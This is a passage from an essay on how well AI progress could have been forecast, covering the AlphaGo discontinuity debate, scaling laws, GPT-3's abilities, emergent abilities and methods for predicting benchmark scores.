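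Brundage had already set out the main reply in February 2016. The old trend came from small teams with small computers, so a fair comparison has to adjust for hardware, data and effort. With those adjustments, Brundage thought AlphaGo was perhaps a few years early but didn't obviously depart from the trend. I find this persuasive as an explanation of the cause, but it is less useful for forecasting than it seems, because someone in 2014 would still have had to predict that Google would spend that much on a board game. Brundage reports that game-AI experts who met around that time agreed that a concerted effort by Google or others could speed up progress. This was a useful conditional forecast, but it didn't include a date.

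In a 2021 discussion with Ajeya Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that Go programs had improved by about one "stone" a year from 1980 to 2015. (A stone is a unit of handicap, which Christiano treated as a fixed difference of about 230 Elo points.) The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was 4–5 stones stronger than the best programs of 2012, about four years earlier. That gain was roughly on trend, and one of the stones came from extra hardware during play.

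The result for AlphaGo's successors is quite different. Christiano put the best of them about 3,200 Elo points above the 2012 program, against an earlier rate of about 200 a year. Over five years the trend would have added 1,000 points, so the gap is

D = (3,200 − 1,000) / 200 = 11 years.

At least two of those years came from the hardware used during play, and ratings from games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate differences in strength. In the discussion, Christiano gave estimates of five years and up, and settled on about ten, the point at which AI Impacts starts calling a discontinuity "substantial". The first superhuman Go program therefore arrived close to the date expected from the earlier trend, and the programs of the next two years were far ahead of that trend.

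Yudkowsky objected that someone might have chosen stones as the measure of playing strength after the event because they made the line look smooth, and he doubted whether the 2012 programs deserved their amateur ratings. Christiano replied that the graph of Go progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. The doubt about ratings is harder to dismiss. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* quotes the Go programmer David Fotland's warning that the early data is poor because programs rarely entered human tournaments. There is also no public record of how strong DeepMind's unpublished versions were, so we can't tell whether progress inside the company was smooth.

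This dispute has limited relevance to generality because both sides considered AlphaGo narrow. Yudkowsky accepted that it "clearly isn't a general AI" and treated it as evidence about the speed of progress. The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the original debate, regarded Go as a narrow technology, in which sudden gains are weak evidence about systems that must do many things well. Even if AlphaGo had undisputedly achieved a ten-year jump in Go, its breadth would still be one game.

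### The missing curve for transfer

Brundage did argue in the same February 2016 post that general systems would need transfer learning, which means using what a system has learned on one task to do better on another, and that this field had "yet to have its Atari/AlphaGo moment". In January 2017, Brundage gave a 70% chance of a "really impressive" result in transfer learning within the year.

Brundage had no score to extrapolate, so he had to define "really impressive" by its reception: a paper in *Science* or *Nature*, a major conference talk, wide press coverage or the agreement of seven out of ten experts. The forecast failed. Brundage consulted Sebastian Ruder, a transfer learning researcher, who saw significant progress but no single achievement that most experts would have picked out. Brundage concluded that excitement around the field had been a poor basis for the forecast, because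 researchers are also drawn to problems for their difficulty.

Such a result could have come from Universe, which OpenAI released in December 2016. It let an agent use more than a thousand games, websites and other programs in the same way, by viewing the screen and controlling a virtual keyboard and mouse. OpenAI wanted a single agent that could use its experience in some of these environments to master unfamiliar ones quickly. Reinforcement learning worked fairly well on some simple browser games, but no such agent appeared. By 2018 OpenAI had replaced Universe with a collection of older console games.

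Universe shows that researchers in 2016 already had the clear goal of building one agent that could do nearly anything on a computer. But an agent that starts with random weights has to learn by trial and error what a button or a menu is for, and on many tasks it will almost never get a reward by chance. Because every task used the same screen and keyboard, researchers could try one agent on all of them, but the shared interface didn't give the agent any knowledge to carry from one task to another.

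OpenAI measured transfer in 2018 by testing an agent on levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog* that it hadn't seen. Practice on other levels roughly doubled the score of one standard method, to about 3,100, while people scored about 7,400. The measurement was useful, but it covered only one series of games and came too late to give forecasters in 2017 a trend.

DeepMind's Gato, published in May 2022, came much closer to being one network for many tasks. With a single set of weights, it could play Atari games, caption images, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. DeepMind trained it on 604 tasks, and it reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of them. Gato was a transformer, the same kind of network as GPT-3, and it learned by imitation. DeepMind turned images, words, button presses and arm movements into one long sequence and trained Gato to predict what came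 next.

Gato is good evidence that one network can store a wide range of skills. It is much weaker evidence of transfer, because many of the examples it imitated came from specialist agents that had learned each task separately by reinforcement learning. Adding a task still generally meant collecting demonstrations and training further. Earlier training reduced the work this took for some new tasks, but didn't help with the Atari game Boxing. GPT-3 had been performing new language tasks from a few examples for two years when Gato appeared, so Gato followed a transition that had already happened outside games.

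Brundage came close to asking about that transition in the AlphaGo post, wondering whether anyone should be surprised if Google soon announced an assistant with an excellent command of language, trained on the company's huge collections of data. Brundage called the question difficult to answer and had no equivalent of the Atari graph to consult. By January 2018, Brundage had noticed a possible substitute, a paper in which researchers at the Chinese company Baidu found that performance on many deep learning problems improves predictably with more data. Brundage was considering using its methods for future forecasts.

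## General language models, 2017 to 2022

In January 2017, published scores gave little reason to expect a jump in progress on language tasks. Deep learning had pushed results above the earlier trend in speech recognition in 2011 and in image recognition in 2012, but it had not done so for language. Programs had improved fairly steadily at SAT analogies, which ask which pairs of words are related in the same way, and had become about as accurate as the average American college applicant, but none of the leading programs used deep learning. Researchers had used neural networks since 2014 to choose the sentence that answers a question, but the results had not risen above the earlier trend. An older statistical method still held the record for recognising paraphrases.

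Someone relying on benchmark trends at the time had no good reason to reject the plausible but mistaken guess that deep learning suited images and sounds better than words. Each benchmark score also covered a single task, so none measured breadth.

### From one neuron to many tasks

The first hint came in April 2017. Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They found that one unit inside it tracked whether a review was positive or negative, although they had given the network no labels. A simple classifier using the network's internal state set a record on a standard sentiment test, and it needed far fewer labelled examples than earlier systems to match their results. A careful reader could have inferred that a network trained to predict text also learns things nobody set out to teach it. But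 this was one task, and an unusually favourable one, since knowing whether a customer is angry helps to predict the rest of a review.

In June 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design in which each word can draw directly on the other words in the input. They built it for translation. It was well suited to training on many chips, and OpenAI later used it for every GPT model.

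In January 2018, Jeremy Howard published ULMFiT with Sebastian Ruder, the transfer learning researcher whom Brundage consulted about the failed forecast for 2017. They pretrained a language model on Wikipedia and fine-tuned copies of it on six text classification tasks, cutting the error by 18–24% on most of them. This was close to the kind of result that Brundage had given a 70% chance, and it came less than three weeks after the deadline, though it may not have been famous enough to count. A month later, a team led by Matthew Peters published ELMo, which fed the internal states of a pretrained language model into existing programs for six different tasks and improved on the best previous result in all six. By the spring of 2018, there was good evidence that a single round of pretraining helped with many language tasks, but each task still needed its own program or fine-tuned copy of the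 model.

Bryan McCann and colleagues at Salesforce tried to remove that limitation in June 2018 with decaNLP, a set of ten tasks that they rewrote as questions about a piece of text. To get a translation, for example, they asked the network what the German translation was. They trained one network on all ten tasks and added its ten scores into a total out of 1,000. This total was the closest thing yet to a published measure of breadth, but it was new, so there were no earlier scores to extrapolate from. The network also needed labelled examples of all ten tasks. Readers could learn from decaNLP that an ordinary question can specify which task a network should do.

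OpenAI published GPT-1 in the same month. It was a transformer with 117 million parameters, or adjustable weights, trained to predict text using about 7,000 unpublished books. Fine-tuned copies set records on nine of twelve tasks. In hindsight, a side experiment was more informative than those records. Radford and colleagues tested the model on several tasks without fine-tuning, and its scores rose steadily as pretraining continued. They used this result to help explain why pretraining works, but it was also an early trend line for what a single trained model could do without being retrained.

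Four months later, Google's BERT clearly beat GPT-1. BERT learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap, and fine-tuned copies set records on eleven tasks. It needed fine-tuning for each task, however, and was poorly suited to writing text. Anyone choosing a design by its benchmark scores in late 2018 would have chosen BERT, although GPT-1's design was the one that became general.

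GPT-2 followed in February 2019, with 1.5 billion parameters and a training set of about 8 million web pages. OpenAI tested it on tasks it hadn't been specifically trained to do. To get a summary, for instance, the researchers added "TL;DR:" after an article and let the model continue. Most of the results were poor. Brown and colleagues later pointed out that GPT-2 answered only 4% of the questions in one factual test, and scored more than 35 points below the best trained system at answering questions about a passage. But OpenAI had tested four sizes of model, and the scores tended to rise with the logarithm of size. This gave the public a rough trend, with four data points, for tasks a model hadn't been trained to do. February 2019 is probably the earliest that anyone could have based a forecast of a general language model on measurements.

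### What the loss curves predicted

A second line of evidence concerned loss. At Baidu, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks on larger and larger portions of the same data in four fields: translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In all four, the error followed a power law,

error = α × m^β,

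where m is the amount of training data and β is a negative number that sets how steeply the error falls. Two quite different network designs had almost the same β for language, so a better design lowered the curve without making it steeper.

For models that predict words, β was about −0.066. Doubling the data cut the loss by 4.4%, and halving the loss would have taken about 39,000 times as much data. For speech and images, β was around −0.3. This comparison is loose because the fields measured error differently, but someone ranking them by slope in December 2017 would have put language last. Hestness and colleagues wrote that language models would need significantly more data to improve significantly.

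In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, extended this work to transformers and to the other two things a developer can increase, model size and training compute. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. If nothing else limits performance, the loss for a model with N parameters is

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076,

and the loss for training compute C, spent efficiently, is

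L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050.

C is in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5%.

GPT-3 provides a test, because OpenAI trained it four months later with far more compute than the runs behind these formulas. It took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, about twice OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero. The compute formula predicts a loss of (3.1 × 10⁸ / 3,640)^0.050, or about 1.76. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2020) estimated the actual loss at about 1.73 from a curve in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. The match is partly luck, because the models were trained on different collections of text, but the prediction was clearly good.

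Gwern also wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second is in nats, the unit used above. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the fall was about a quarter. That is equivalent, on average, to narrowing the next token (a word or part of a word) from about ten equally likely options to between five and six.

Kaplan and colleagues also noted that their formulas for compute and data contradict each other if extended far enough, so at least one must fail. They estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a loss of 1.7, give or take a factor of ten in compute. GPT-3's training compute was within a factor of three of that estimate. A reader in January 2020 who expected the curve to flatten at about the scale of GPT-3 could have cited this paper in support.

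Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger models and relatively little for extra text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces models such as GPT-3 to this advice, although DeepMind showed in 2022 that Kaplan and colleagues had underestimated the value of more text. An outsider could use the formulas to predict the gain from a bigger model, but not whether anybody would pay for one.

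The outsider also could not tell what such a model would be able to do. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and most abilities affect only a tiny part of that text. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a certain kind of reasoning, and the probability a model gives the correct token rises from 1% to 90% on those tokens. The model has gone from nearly useless to reliable at that reasoning, but its average loss has fallen by only ln(90)/10,000, or 0.00045. In a real example from Gwern, a model that always chooses correctly between "he" and "she" improves on one that guesses by less than 0.02 bits per character.

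Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth improvement in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in ability. They compared it to economic growth, which can be smooth for decades without indicating which technologies are behind it.

### What GPT-3 could do

OpenAI gave GPT-3 nearly the same design as GPT-2. With 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2 and ten times the size of any earlier model of its type. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 and seven smaller models, the smallest with 125 million parameters. They tested each model with no worked examples, with one, and with as many as would fit in its input of about 2,000 tokens.

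| Test | GPT-2, no examples | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier system trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage, in conversation (CoQA) | 55 | 85 | 91 |
| Trivia, answered from memory (TriviaQA) | – | 71 | 61 |
| Questions people typed into Google, answered from memory | 4 | 30 | 37 |
| French to English translation (BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations) | 11.5 | 39 | 35 |
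| Eight mixed language tasks (SuperGLUE) | – | 72 | 89 |
| Reading questions from Chinese high-school English exams (RACE) | – | 47 | 90 |

GPT-3 could also unscramble words, use an invented word correctly after seeing one definition, do three-digit arithmetic, and write short news articles that people found hard to tell from real ones. It did badly at judging whether one statement follows from another on questions designed to fool language models.

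GPT-3 beat the best specialised system on only two of the six tests in the table, and one of those was translation into English, the language of most of its training text. If the standard is lowered to doing something useful, GPT-3 met it in nearly every family of language task that researchers had tested. GPT-2 had been weak at most of them.

The worked examples also helped the larger models more. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, scores without examples rose steadily with model size, while scores with a few examples rose faster. Brown and colleagues had expected something like this. Loss was improving smoothly and tends to go along with task performance, so they reasoned that the ability to learn from examples in the input might improve strongly too. But they published this hypothesis together with the results, so it can't count as a public forecast.

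### Was GPT-3 a discontinuity?

GPT-3 was only slightly ahead of the trend in model size. The largest models had grown from 117 million parameters in June 2018 to 17 billion in February 2020, when Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, which is about tenfold every nine months. GPT-3 was another ten times larger and appeared three and a half months later, about half a year earlier than the trend implied, though the trend was less than two years old. Its loss was not much of an outlier either.

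People who thought GPT-3 continued the old trend cited evidence such as its score on Penn Treebank, a long-standing test of how well a model predicts newspaper text. GPT-3 did well, but someone competently following the trend in 2018 could have expected a similar score by about 2020. They also noted that the gain came from spending more on a known method, and that the increase in spending also followed a trend.

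The other side replied that these straight lines tracked the wrong variable. People care whether a model can write working code or whether customers will pay for it, and hardly anyone cares about its score on Penn Treebank. To forecast those outcomes from the score, one has to know in advance which score is good enough. The loss curve had no such threshold marked on it, whereas forecasters of computer Go could mark the rating of human professionals on their graph and see when the curve would cross it.

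Defenders of the trend pointed out that GPT-3 hadn't proved them wrong, because they hadn't forecast that its abilities were impossible or far off. They were also suspicious of a jump that existed only in qualities nobody had measured. Every new product goes from no revenue to some revenue, so AI Impacts sets aside measures that start from zero.

Their critics had a good answer to the first point. Predicting abilities from model size would have been extremely valuable, so if nobody had done it, probably nobody knew how. OpenAI is a partial exception because it spent millions of dollars expecting a larger model to be more capable, but it could make that bet without knowing which abilities would appear. The critics also noted that model sizes increase in large steps. Even if an ability improves smoothly with size, developers who jump from 17 to 175 billion parameters can miss all of the gradual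 improvement.

Both sides were largely right, because they were answering different questions. GPT-3's loss was foreseeable in January 2020, and the general direction had been visible since GPT-2, but no one could have foreseen from either source which tasks GPT-3 could do. No one can establish whether few-shot learning itself jumped, because the seven smaller models that would show its earlier trend came out in the same paper as GPT-3.

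### The scaling hypothesis and a cool reception

Gwern drew the boldest conclusion from GPT-3. According to the scaling hypothesis, once researchers have a network design that keeps improving with size, they can get increasingly sophisticated behaviour just by training larger versions on more varied data, without designing each ability separately.

Arithmetic illustrates the proposed mechanism. A network that has seen a few sums can reduce its loss most easily by memorising them. Memorising millions of sums would take up a large share of its weights, so at some point learning a general procedure for addition becomes the easier way to predict the text. Gwern thought the same pressure, applied to thousands of kinds of pattern, would eventually favour a general ability to pick up new tasks, and that GPT-2 had been too small or too briefly trained to get there. This explanation was plausible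 after the event, but it didn't indicate when such abilities would appear. Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively that few-shot learning would appear at this size.

Gwern had also been surprised. Gwern thought, based on other large models of 2019 and early 2020, that the curves were starting to bend and that going beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. Even after GPT-3, the formula for loss was of limited help. It gave a loss of about 1.24 for a model with 1,000 times as much compute, but Gwern wrote "I don't know" about what such a model would learn.

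Other researchers were slow to react. By Gwern's account, GPT-3 met little interest and some scorn when it appeared in May 2020, and critics called it a waste to train so large a model for moderate gains on benchmarks. Attention grew that summer, after OpenAI began letting outsiders try the model. In late October, five months after publication, no other model of the same type had passed even Turing-NLG's 17 billion parameters. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern recalls that within half a year the GPT-3 paper had won a best-paper award and researchers were saying they had expected it.

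Gwern was a committed advocate of scaling and seems to have judged the reaction largely from online discussion, so his account is probably exaggerated. The absence of rival models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a training run of this size takes months to prepare. Still, if many specialists failed to recognise the transition even after the paper came out, probably few had foreseen it.

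Gwern's forecast about the field was too pessimistic. In 2020 Gwern thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophy because of GPT-3. In April 2022, *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022) listed four later large models that had set few-shot records and announced a fifth, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM.

### Extrapolating the benchmark scores

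The results for GPT-3 and its seven smaller versions gave forecasters something new, a set of curves for many tasks at once. Lukas Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, used them to forecast later models. The method had three steps:

1. Group the benchmarks into eleven categories, and rescale each score so that 0 means guessing and 100% means the best achievable result.
2. Plot the few-shot scores of the eight models against the logarithm of their loss, and fit a straight line and an S-shaped curve.
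3. Use Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws to estimate the size, data and compute needed to reach each lower loss.

Most categories of benchmarks improved at similar rates, and GPT-3 performed about as well as expected from the smaller models' results. In OpenAI's paper, the average across all benchmarks had seemed to improve faster at the largest model sizes. Finnveden found that much of this acceleration came from arithmetic, which accounted for ten of the benchmarks and improved suddenly. Giving each category equal weight made the acceleration much smaller.

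Finnveden estimated that near-perfect scores would take at least 1,000 times more compute, costing about $1 billion at 2020 prices. They would more likely than not arrive by the time compute had grown by a factor of 100,000 to a million. These figures assumed no better methods, and Finnveden expected better software and cheaper hardware to reduce the cost considerably. The central guess was that scores would follow the S-shaped curves, with the straight lines as an alternative that implied faster progress. There were too few data points to tell where a curve would start to level off.

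PaLM provided the first real test. In *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022), Finnveden left the old curves as they were and added the new scores:

| Compared with the forecast | Categories |
|---|---|
| Above | SuperGLUE |
| On trend | Common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension |
| Below | Completing passages, working out what a pronoun refers to, factual questions |
| Average of all categories | On trend |

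This is a good result for a forecast made well over a year earlier from eight models, but Finnveden gave several reasons for caution. The average depends on an arbitrary choice of weights. Google hadn't published PaLM's loss, so Finnveden inferred it from the model's size and data. Two years of improvements in methods should also have put PaLM above the old curves, so matching them could count as a slight disappointment.

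In 2023 Finnveden added GPT-4, for which OpenAI had reported results on only four of the more than twenty benchmarks. GPT-4 scored above the forecast on one, below it on two and matched it on the fourth, and the average was again on trend. By then the best models were close to the maximum on these tests, which left little room for a forecast to be badly wrong.

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* reports an average error of 6 percentage points when an S-shaped curve fitted to average scores on two large sets of tasks is extended over a tenfold increase in compute. The method needs models that have already made some progress, because a curve fitted only to low scores is a poor guide to when a steep rise will begin. Someone trying to forecast GPT-3 in 2019 had this problem, since GPT-2's scores on many tasks were close to the floor. After GPT-3, forecasters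 could predict scores on existing language tests fairly well because the transition had already happened.

### ChatGPT

Most of the public first noticed language models when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its model was better than the original GPT-3, but OpenAI had finished training the version it was based on early that year and had been selling access to closely related models for months. The release therefore did not coincide with a notable jump in loss or benchmark scores.

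ChatGPT differed from the GPT-3 of 2020 mainly in its further training and in how people could use it. A plain language model continues whatever text it is given, so a user who types a question may get back a list of similar questions. OpenAI had addressed this with InstructGPT, described in early 2022. It paid people to write good answers to requests and to rank the model's own answers. It then fine-tuned the model on the written answers and used reinforcement learning to make it more likely to give the kinds of answers people ranked highly. People preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

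This training also removed most of the remaining effort of giving the model a new task. Users of the original GPT-3 often had to work out a suitable prompt and supply examples, while ChatGPT users could usually just ask for what they wanted. Anyone could use ChatGPT on a free website, and by one widely reported estimate it had 100 million monthly users within two months of its release.

In May 2022, Gwern had predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give ordinary users direct access to their models. In a later note to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern calls this the most important wrong prediction in the piece. Gwern attributes ChatGPT's success to a somewhat improved InstructGPT and a more convenient website, and says nobody inside or outside OpenAI saw it coming. Gwern thinks such moments are impossible to predict, partly because people don't know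 in advance what will convince them. That may be too strong, since the InstructGPT comparison had already shown how much people preferred a model trained to follow requests, though it couldn't be used to estimate how many would sign up.

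## Abilities that appear suddenly as models grow

Curves fitted to benchmark scores are of little use when every small model scores zero or no better than chance and a larger one suddenly does well. Since 2022 researchers have argued about how real these sudden rises are, and have looked for measurements of small models that give earlier warning.

### GPT-3's arithmetic

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph of score against training compute, the score stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance. Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples from earlier papers and concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities simply by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models.

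The best-known example is addition. Brown and colleagues showed each of their eight models 50 solved problems, then tested it on 2,000 random new ones. They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 4.1% | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 3.5% | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.55% |
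| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% |

A forecaster with only the six smallest models would have seen the three-digit addition score rise only from 0.15% to 0.9% while the models became more than 50 times larger. Two-digit addition gave some warning, reaching 12% while three-digit addition was still below 1%, but not enough to suggest a three-digit score of 80%. GPT-3 doesn't seem to have memorised the sums. A search of its training text found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test, and the model often made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1.

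Loss fell smoothly across the same models. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes another jump, on a much broader test of four-option questions covering 57 subjects. Guessing gives a score of 25%. DeepMind's Gopher models scored under 30% at every size below 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion.

GPT-3 scored no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and in 2020 nobody could have told from its flat scores whether the task needed a new kind of model or just a bigger one. Brown and colleagues suspected GPT-3's design, and suggested training a model of similar size that could read text in both directions. But Google's PaLM, which had the same one-directional design, later rose above chance when Google scaled it from 62 to 540 billion parameters.

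The scale at which an ability appears also changes. In one early experiment, fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks, and helped only at around 100 billion. Soon afterwards, another team found that it helped smaller models of a different design. So even a correct estimate of the threshold could have been out of date within months.

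### How steady gains can look abrupt

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has k tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is

p^k.

Since the loss on a token is −ln p, this also equals e^(−k × loss). A steady fall in loss can therefore produce a very uneven rise in the score. The made-up example below assumes each digit is one token and the loss halves each time the model grows tenfold.

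| Relative size | Loss per digit | Each digit right | All five digits right | Average wrong digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero and the next would get about two right. Someone plotting those scores would see an ability appear suddenly at the third model, although accuracy per digit had been rising all along.

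Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored each answer by how many digits would need changing to correct it, instead of requiring a perfect answer, the models improved smoothly with size. The original tests had too few questions to measure very low scores, so the researchers generated many more. They found that even the smallest model did better than chance when only perfect answers counted.

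They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. Over 92% of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent there depended on one of two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives a point only if the model rates the correct option as the most probable. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored one family of Google models with the Brier score, which gives credit for partial confidence, its jumps disappeared. (The 92% would be less striking if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two rules anyway.)

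Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues made jumps appear on purpose. A small network that compresses and restores images improved smoothly with size, but it seemed to gain an ability suddenly when they counted only images restored to within a fixed error. This is convincing evidence that a scoring rule can create a jump. It can't show that scoring created every published jump, and they say they aren't ruling out emergent abilities.

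### What the critique leaves unexplained

A rough check on GPT-3's own scores suggests that the p^k argument explains much of the jump, though not all of it. If three digits have to be right, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of the three-digit score, which is 11% for the smallest model, 21% at 6.7 billion parameters, 44% at 13 billion and 93% at 175 billion. This curve is much gentler than that of the original scores, but it still bends, rising about 10 points over the first 54-fold increase in size and about 72 points over the next 26-fold increase. The digits aren't really independent and many of the answers have four, but a calculation with four digits gives a similar bend. The four models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested included none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so their smooth curve has a large gap where the strict score rises most.

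Wei and colleagues had raised the scoring objection themselves. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer fell as small models grew, even while their scores stayed close to chance. They couldn't use this hidden progress to predict the scale at which the scores would rise. They also pointed out that strict scoring of the final answer doesn't explain why the intermediate steps become good enough to produce that answer.

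Multiple-choice scores also depend on the probability a model gives to the wrong options, which *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies as the reason they are hard to predict. A model that gives the right option a 30% probability and no other option more than 25% gets the point. A larger model might give the right option 40% but a wrong one 45%, and lose the point. To predict the score, a forecaster has to know how the probability of every option will change.

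A small test in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) shows how this can happen. Researchers asked GPT-3 family models who the first and second presidents of the United States were. The smallest gave little probability to either correct name. Larger ones recognised that the question was about presidents but favoured George Washington both times, and only the largest answered both correctly. The loss on the correct answers fell smoothly even though the answers changed in stages.

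People also often care about the strict score, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong and a program with one wrong character may not run. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure may depend on what people want, and Quanta Magazine reports that other scientists don't think their work fully dispels the idea of emergence. I think the critique is most useful to forecasters as advice to measure the probability of a right answer in small models, because it may be rising long before the score does.

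### Forecasting GPT-4 before it was finished

OpenAI used this approach for GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it first predicted the model's final loss on a collection of its own code that was not in the training data. It fitted the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

to smaller models trained in the same way, none of which had used more than one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much compute OpenAI spent. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after training began, without using any results from the run, and describes it as highly accurate.

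The second forecast was closer to a prediction of what GPT-4 could do. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI fitted

−average of ln(pass rate) = α × C^(−k),

where α and k are positive constants. To see how this can reveal an ability early, suppose a small model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, so that −ln(0.01) is 4.6. If every tenfold increase in compute halves that number, a thousandfold increase brings it down to 0.58, which is a pass rate of 56%. A test that allowed one attempt per problem would probably have recorded the small model as unable to do it.

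OpenAI registered these predictions before training ended. It sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and reported that the forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for most of the others. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI published the fit as a graph and did not give a number for the error.

The forecast left out the 15 hardest problems. The method needs every model in the fit to solve a problem at least occasionally, because nobody can estimate a very low pass rate reliably and the logarithm of zero is undefined. It therefore works only for abilities that small models already show occasionally, and the most surprising abilities are likely to be ones that small models lack entirely. The forecast also looked much further ahead in compute than in time, and outsiders saw the predictions only when OpenAI published them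 with the results.

OpenAI gives a task called Hindsight Neglect as an example where performance remained hard to predict. The model has to judge from the odds whether a bet was worth taking, even when the result was misleadingly good or bad. Before GPT-4, larger models did worse at this, apparently because they relied more on the result. GPT-4 did better, although extending the earlier trend would have predicted a further decline.

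### Using other people's models

Few researchers can afford to train a series of models just to fit a curve. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used models that other organisations had already released. They took the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks and found that three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation in scores. The first number measured a kind of general ability and captured nearly 80% by itself.

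If S stands for those numbers, the method has two steps:

1. Within one family of models, S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Families differ in how much S they get from the same compute.
2. Across all families, an S-shaped curve relates S to the score on a harder task.

A single model family usually has only three to five sizes, which makes it hard to tell a sudden jump from a steep but gradual rise. Ruan and colleagues used dozens of models and found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves, which they could predict from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. They also report that they precisely predicted GPT-4's scores on tests of agents using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, and that programming ability mattered most for those scores.

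The GPT-4 result is only partly a forecast. OpenAI hadn't published GPT-4's compute, so Ruan and colleagues placed the model on the curve using its scores on the simpler benchmarks. They predicted one set of scores from another after the model existed. To predict a model that nobody has trained, a forecaster must also estimate its place on the curve from its compute, assuming that the developer will turn compute into ability as efficiently as before. Ruan and colleagues did publish their fitted formulas in advance so that others could test them on later models.

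Charlie Snell and colleagues proposed a different method in 2024 for tasks on which current models score no better than chance. They fine-tuned small models on the task itself, with varying amounts of training data. Fine-tuning made the ability appear in smaller models than it otherwise would, and with more data it appeared in even smaller ones. They fitted a curve to this trend to estimate how large a model would need to be to have the ability without fine-tuning. In some cases, this correctly predicted whether models with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. That is a much shorter lead than OpenAI's factor of a thousand, but OpenAI's method wouldn't have worked on these tasks.

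### Luck in training

All these methods treat a model's size or compute as if it determined what the model can do. Recent work suggests that luck also matters. Before training, a developer sets a network's weights to random numbers, which depend on a starting value called a seed. Zhao and colleagues found in 2026 that on many tasks, models of the same size either solve the task reliably or fail completely, depending on the seed. Larger models are more likely to succeed.

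*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when such abilities appear in Pythia, a public collection of language models. The study used five model sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten models of each size trained with different random seeds. In one test, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, while all ten succeeded at both 160 and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, but models of the same size learned it at different times.

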